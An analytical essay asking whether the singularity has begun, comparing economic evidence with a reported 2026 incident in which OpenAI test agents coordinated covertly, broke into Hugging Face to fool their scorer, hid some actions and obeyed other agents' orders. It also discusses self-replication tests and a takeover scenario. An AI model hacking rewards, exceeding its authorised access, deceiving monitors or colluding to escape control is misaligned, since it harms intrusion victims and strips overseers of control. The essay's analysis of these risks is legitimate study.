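They have developed the argument in several later essays. In May 2025 they wrote that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability will suddenly transform the economy. In July they asked whether AI might slow science by increasing the number of papers without increasing progress. In September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discussed AI's unpredictable effects, noting that cars and social media also had social effects that nobody foresaw. AI companions have surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened. On this view, failed predictions are to be expected with any powerful technology and are not evidence of a singularity.

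A critic writing as oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to that conclusion, but the obstacles to adoption remain.

The speed at which AI spread inside Anthropic is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. In little more than a year, Claude went from writing very little of the company's merged code to writing most of it. Diffusion can evidently be very fast when the same company invents the technology, builds the tools and uses them. If that company's product is AI research, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold back the research.

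### Clark's argument from science

Clark began his Bangkok lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", by saying that there is only one of him and that he needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. AI systems don't have these limits. Clark thinks AI can reverse the long decline in research productivity by giving every scientist hundreds or thousands of expert assistants.

His evidence comes from several fields. AI has contributed solutions to old mathematical problems, researchers have used it to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI largely designed are now in trials. Most of these uses rely on the same underlying model, so improving it can help many sciences at once.

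He also expects new general-purpose technologies, like the internet, to arrive more often. This could answer Narayanan and Kapoor even if they are right about diffusion. If each technology still took 40 years to spread, a world absorbing ten at once would change much faster than one absorbing them one at a time.

But nearly all of Clark's examples belong to the invention stage. Drug candidates still have to go through years of trials, and many fail. Mathematics is his best case, because a proof is finished once someone has checked it. OpenAI's 722 papers, which mathematicians could hardly read without AI, fit his description of progress that people struggle to keep up with. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that output can rise faster than understanding.

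Clark also said that the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030, compared with just over $30 trillion now. The figure comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, who modelled three cases:

- **Modest:** AI matters about as much as the internet did. Output reaches $34.1 trillion in 2030, 1.6 per cent more than without AI.
- **Substantial:** AI can do half of all knowledge work, though firms don't use it for everything it could do. Output reaches $36.3 trillion, 8.3 per cent more.
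- **Extreme:** AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own. Output reaches $44.4 trillion, 32.4 per cent more.

Financial Express stresses that the largest figure is not a prediction. The extreme scenario assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself and that businesses adopt it very quickly, so it can't be evidence that either will happen. The scenario also leaves out robots that could do manual work, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*. Anton Korinek, who leads this research at Anthropic, shares some of the sceptics' caution. He told NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

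### Adoption, productivity and growth so far

In November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. But only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. Some companies have also gone back to hiring. Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report in which executives say AI's costs and limitations require more people.

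The most encouraging productivity estimate comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab. According to Fortune (2026), he estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. Statisticians had cut their count of new jobs that year from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, which implies more output per worker. If the higher rate lasted, productivity would double in 26 years instead of 50, which would make people much richer but would still be far from explosive growth.

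One year's figure also can't show that AI was the cause. By July 2026 Brynjolfsson's own lab saw no break in labour productivity and rated the indicator neutral. Output growth was close to its historical average.

Economists' forecasts vary widely, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two of them. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 1 per cent in total to American output over ten years, or roughly 1.5 per cent with a large investment boom. Goldman Sachs suggests that widespread adoption could add 7 per cent to world output over the same period, which is still less than one extra percentage point of growth a year.

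AI companies and their investors are betting on much more. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is good evidence of what the firms expect, but it doesn't show that they are right, since many nineteenth-century railway investors were just as confident and lost their money.

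Official statistics could be missing benefits that people get for free. To estimate these benefits, researchers ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* finds that the average valuation fell slightly between March and July 2026, which gives little support for a hidden boom.

For now, the economic figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor. The figures count less against Clark's forecast, because he expects science to speed up over the coming years and discoveries usually take time to affect output. But Clark also said that the singularity had already begun, and national statistics don't yet show any sign of it.

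### Electricity and the internet

Electricity changed almost everything about daily life in rich countries, but slowly. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big improvements came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. The internet spread faster and changed how people shop, work and find partners.

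Neither electricity nor the internet brought a lasting jump in economic growth. Both belong to what Robin Hanson would call the industrial growth mode. In Nordhaus's figures, American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since about 1970, a period that includes the whole history of the public internet. A technology can therefore transform daily life without producing explosive growth or amounting to a singularity.

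Nordhaus distinguishes a singularity from ordinary technologies for a different reason. Steam, electricity and online shopping multiply human work, whereas the machines of a singularity would replace the intelligence behind it. An airline that goes from two pilots per plane to one doubles each pilot's output, but if it then goes to none, output per pilot has no limit.

Past automation also left people with new work, because innovation kept creating tasks that machines couldn't do. Nordhaus describes this as a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones, and thinks automation would win if superintelligent machines did the automating. A sufficiently general AI could learn new jobs as they appeared, whereas an electric motor could never learn the jobs that electricity created, such as electrician or radio announcer.

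## Independence from human control

Even if a machine could learn any new job, people would still decide which jobs to give it. Under many definitions of the singularity, people would lose that decision too. Marcus quotes one in which "technological growth accelerates beyond human control", and the one Benjamin Rosman gave TechCentral also mentions control.

"Independence from human control" can refer to technology as a whole or to particular machines. If rival companies were each afraid to stop first, the growth of AI could be out of anyone's control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. The phrase is also ambiguous when applied to a particular machine. It can mean that the machine acts without supervision, acts against instructions, chooses its own goals, or can keep running without human maintenance.

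### Four kinds of independence

An agent acts without supervision if nobody watches or approves its steps. Shivam describes an attack that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent broke into a company's computers, encrypted more than 1,300 records and demanded a ransom. When one of its logins failed, the agent fixed the problem within 31 seconds. Nobody supervised the agent during the attack, but it presumably still did what the criminals behind it wanted.

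An agent can also break its instructions without any aim of its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. The agent cheated, but only to score well on the task people had set.

A system chooses its own ends if it pursues a goal that nobody assigned to it and that isn't merely a step towards an assigned one. An uploaded mind in a commercial data centre would do this, because it would have a person's ambitions and could form new ones, but its owners could still stop it by cutting the power.

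To survive without human upkeep, a machine needs another source of energy, materials and repairs, but it does not need to make its own choices. Solar-powered robots that mined materials and built copies of themselves in a remote desert would not need people's help, even if they were only doing the work their builders had programmed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents computer security puzzles to test what its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

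The table sets the agents' actions beside what people did at the time.

| Date | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves a note for others during training | |
| Late May | Some reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices, but the significance doesn't reach those who later lead the response |
| 4–6 July | Heavy activity causes an outage | OpenAI rebuilds the system, which erases the messages |
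| 8 July | They set up a new message board | OpenAI has restarted its tests |
| 11–12 July | They break into Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | They turn back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 19 July | They gain full control of a research cluster | OpenAI notices and begins stopping the runs |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The report is based on six days of investigation at OpenAI by two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research. Early accounts, including Shivam's, said that the models broke in to steal the answers to the test. According to the report, the agents worked out within hours how to get the right answer to any puzzle, but they had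 read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

The evidence for this motive is the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. Helping other agents was a motive for 21. So the early accounts described a real motive, but probably not the main one.

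These figures are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied.

The agents often recognised that the break-in was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. They usually went ahead anyway, though a few refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

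### Had control slipped away?

James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that the break-in showed AI had "slipped from our control". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a person. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the investment firm Bridge Capital, told TechCentral that the singularity is sometimes defined as the point when AI "breaks free of our orbit", that the break-in makes this "here and now", and that no regulation will stop it.

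The timeline supports Barrat's claim for these agents. They acted without supervision and against instructions, and OpenAI began stopping the runs only 11 days after the agents set up the second message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

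Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and locked the agents out by 13 July, but OpenAI, which could stop the agents themselves, didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. TechCentral's claim that nobody intervened because "for a week nobody knew" is therefore not quite right.

Sidley's conclusion doesn't follow from any of this. OpenAI stopped the runs once it understood what was happening, and it quarantined the model's weights. The lapse in control ended within two weeks, so it can't show that control is permanently lost.

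Marcus draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that people can still shut AI off. He notes that a human at OpenAI launched the test, and argues that the usual guardrails or a physical barrier to the internet would have prevented the break-in. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter similarly blame "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI, according to The Week.

OpenAI's later experiments give Marcus some support. Its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test when they ran with the software and instructions that surround them in ChatGPT. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is less reassuring because OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

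Even if careless management explains the failure and better precautions would have prevented the attack, OpenAI still lost control. It matters little that a person launched the test, since someone who lights a campfire may still lose control of it.

An off switch also works only if people know when to use it. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing. These were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But investigators rely on the same records, and more extensive deception could delay the decision to switch a system off.

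There have been other lapses besides the July break-in. *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most may be trivial, but with so many cases, agents seem to exceed their instructions regularly.

### Whose goals were the agents pursuing?

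In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Fortune that the incident was reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the developers didn't intend. He said it was not autonomous goal-setting, because the model never deviated from its objective of maximising its score. Most of what METR later found supports him. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had designed. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the puzzles the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, so the agents could probably pass only by cheating.

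"Never deviated" is too strong, though. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances in order to get information for the others. One agent with plenty of computing budget left doubted whether it should end its run early, but agreed when the others urged it to. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead gathered access and information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do.

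The sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Many of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing, because the scorer would detect that they had found the answer improperly. The group was also still mainly trying to beat the scorer.

Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 471* that the swarm could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". This is partly true, but the new goal was close to the old one. Agents that had been trying to pass their own tests began trying to help every agent pass. One agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful about the test, though its run may have ended.

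More troubling, the agents began to follow instructions from other agents. In one case, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's computers because its user had not asked it to. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. The first agent's goal still came from a test that people had set, but the second agent had no authority to give the order.

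The economist Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto makes a broader claim than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. He told Business Insider that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Riemer and Peter agree in their University of Sydney article that a model has no stake in anything.

Pursuing a goal persistently is enough to make a system hard to control, and a system can do that without feelings or bodily needs. If wanting requires either of these, Agrawal may well be right.

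His claim about where purposes originate is weaker. Nobody gave these agents the goal of helping one another. OpenAI thinks they began communicating without authorisation because it had trained models to work in teams, and they carried the habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone. Even if training caused the habit, people's desires also have causes they didn't choose, including their genes and upbringing, and we still call those desires their own.

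Researchers could learn more by telling the agents that the test was over and their scores were final, so that the assigned goal no longer mattered. If the agents kept gathering access to computers, it would be much harder to argue that they were only pursuing a score. The July evidence doesn't show agents doing this, so it is at most weak evidence that they had goals of their own.

### What it would take to leave the human system

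Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape and loss of control would be only part of a singularity. AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which "didn't happen at all".

He is clearly right about self-sustenance. Roden's disconnection requires an artifact to maintain itself outside the human system. The agents could run commands on other companies' computers, but the model depended on OpenAI's chips and electricity. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same time, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the attack soon faded. Nobody knows what ended the runs, but the coordinators could not restart themselves.

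The agents' shared memory was just as vulnerable. When OpenAI erased the first message board, it did so by accident, while repairing something else. (Agents created another within days, so erasing their messages did not stop them from cooperating.)

David Rein of METR, quoted by Mother Jones, describes the agents as "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its [OpenAI's] infrastructure". The description fits these agents better than those on Moltbook, because they divided up work and left notes for successors. But they are still part of the human system, because they run on OpenAI's infrastructure.

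To escape its developer's control, a system would need to obtain a copy of its own weights, buy or steal computing power to run them, keep its software working, and avoid or resist attempts to shut it down. The UK AI Security Institute tested many of these abilities in RepliBench, a set of 20 task families that it published in April 2025. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a computer, setting up copies elsewhere, and keeping them running.

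The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. This is a low standard, since a 7 per cent chance on each attempt is enough to meet it. The models could rent computers and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

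In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests covered separate tasks in simplified settings, and a real escape would require a whole series of them. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time. However, many copies could try, and the July agents gained access to real computer systems that their developers thought were secure. The 2025 results are therefore probably too low for the best models of late 2026, though OpenAI doesn't report that its agents copied their own weights.

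A program that copied itself onto rented or stolen servers would still not be fully disconnected from humans, because it would rely on their power stations, chip factories and repair crews. To do without people, it would need machines that could supply energy and replace worn-out parts, including chips, and today's robots are far from being able to do that.

A hidden program of this kind is hard to classify on Roden's account, in which the human system consists of things that both rely on it and contribute to it. A program that ran on stolen computing power and no longer did anything for people would still need them to keep running, so it would rely on the system without contributing to it, as a parasite does.

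Such a program could still be extremely dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks a takeover would probably begin inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she predicts that by about late February 2027, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running on their developer's computers. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to AI, the group might gain control of the company and its next models.

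Cotra considers the July incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a takeover. That distance is hard to measure, and the July agents made little effort to hide from people. But her scenario shows that AI could escape human control while people still supplied its chips and electricity. Disconnection from those supplies is therefore a poor warning of loss of control, which might come much earlier.

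### An obedient superintelligence

Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence that does what a committee orders and stops when told. The committee orders it to design a more capable successor that is just as obedient, and then another. Each successor takes less time to design than the last. Within a few years the machines have transformed medicine, energy and manufacturing, and scientists can no longer understand the discoveries.

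This machine has far more than human ability. It also improves itself, because the committee approves each successor but contributes nothing to the design. Its gains compound, growth departs from past trends, and most of the world changes. By Good's definition, an intelligence explosion has occurred. He hoped the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, but he did not think an explosion required a rebellious one.

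Von Neumann's, Kurzweil's and Clark's definitions don't require a loss of control either. Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind confined, but he defined the singularity by greater-than-human intelligence, so a superhuman machine that obeys people would still count. Under Rosman's definition, progress becomes hard to predict, understand "or" control, so progress that people can still control could qualify. Only stricter definitions exclude an obedient machine. Examples are the one Marcus quotes and Thorstad's, which requires artificial agents to control humanity's fate.

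A human committee that approves machine designs could have less control than it seems to. If its members can't understand the designs, they will have little idea which ones to approve. Once hospitals and power grids rely on the machines, switching them off could kill many people, so the committee might never dare to do it even if the switch still works.

People could also give up control without any machine disobeying them. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI. He did not think superintelligence made a handover inevitable, though, and said he strongly believed that the industry could build the technology in a way that gave people more power over their lives.

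Even if a committee controlled a superintelligence and the machines obeyed it perfectly, people outside the laboratory could not understand or stop the changes to their world. If "beyond human control" means beyond most people's control, an obedient superintelligence might satisfy even the stricter kind of definition.

Loss of human control is not enough for a singularity. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines before engineers could remove it. Morris could no longer control the program, but it had almost no intelligence and could not improve itself.
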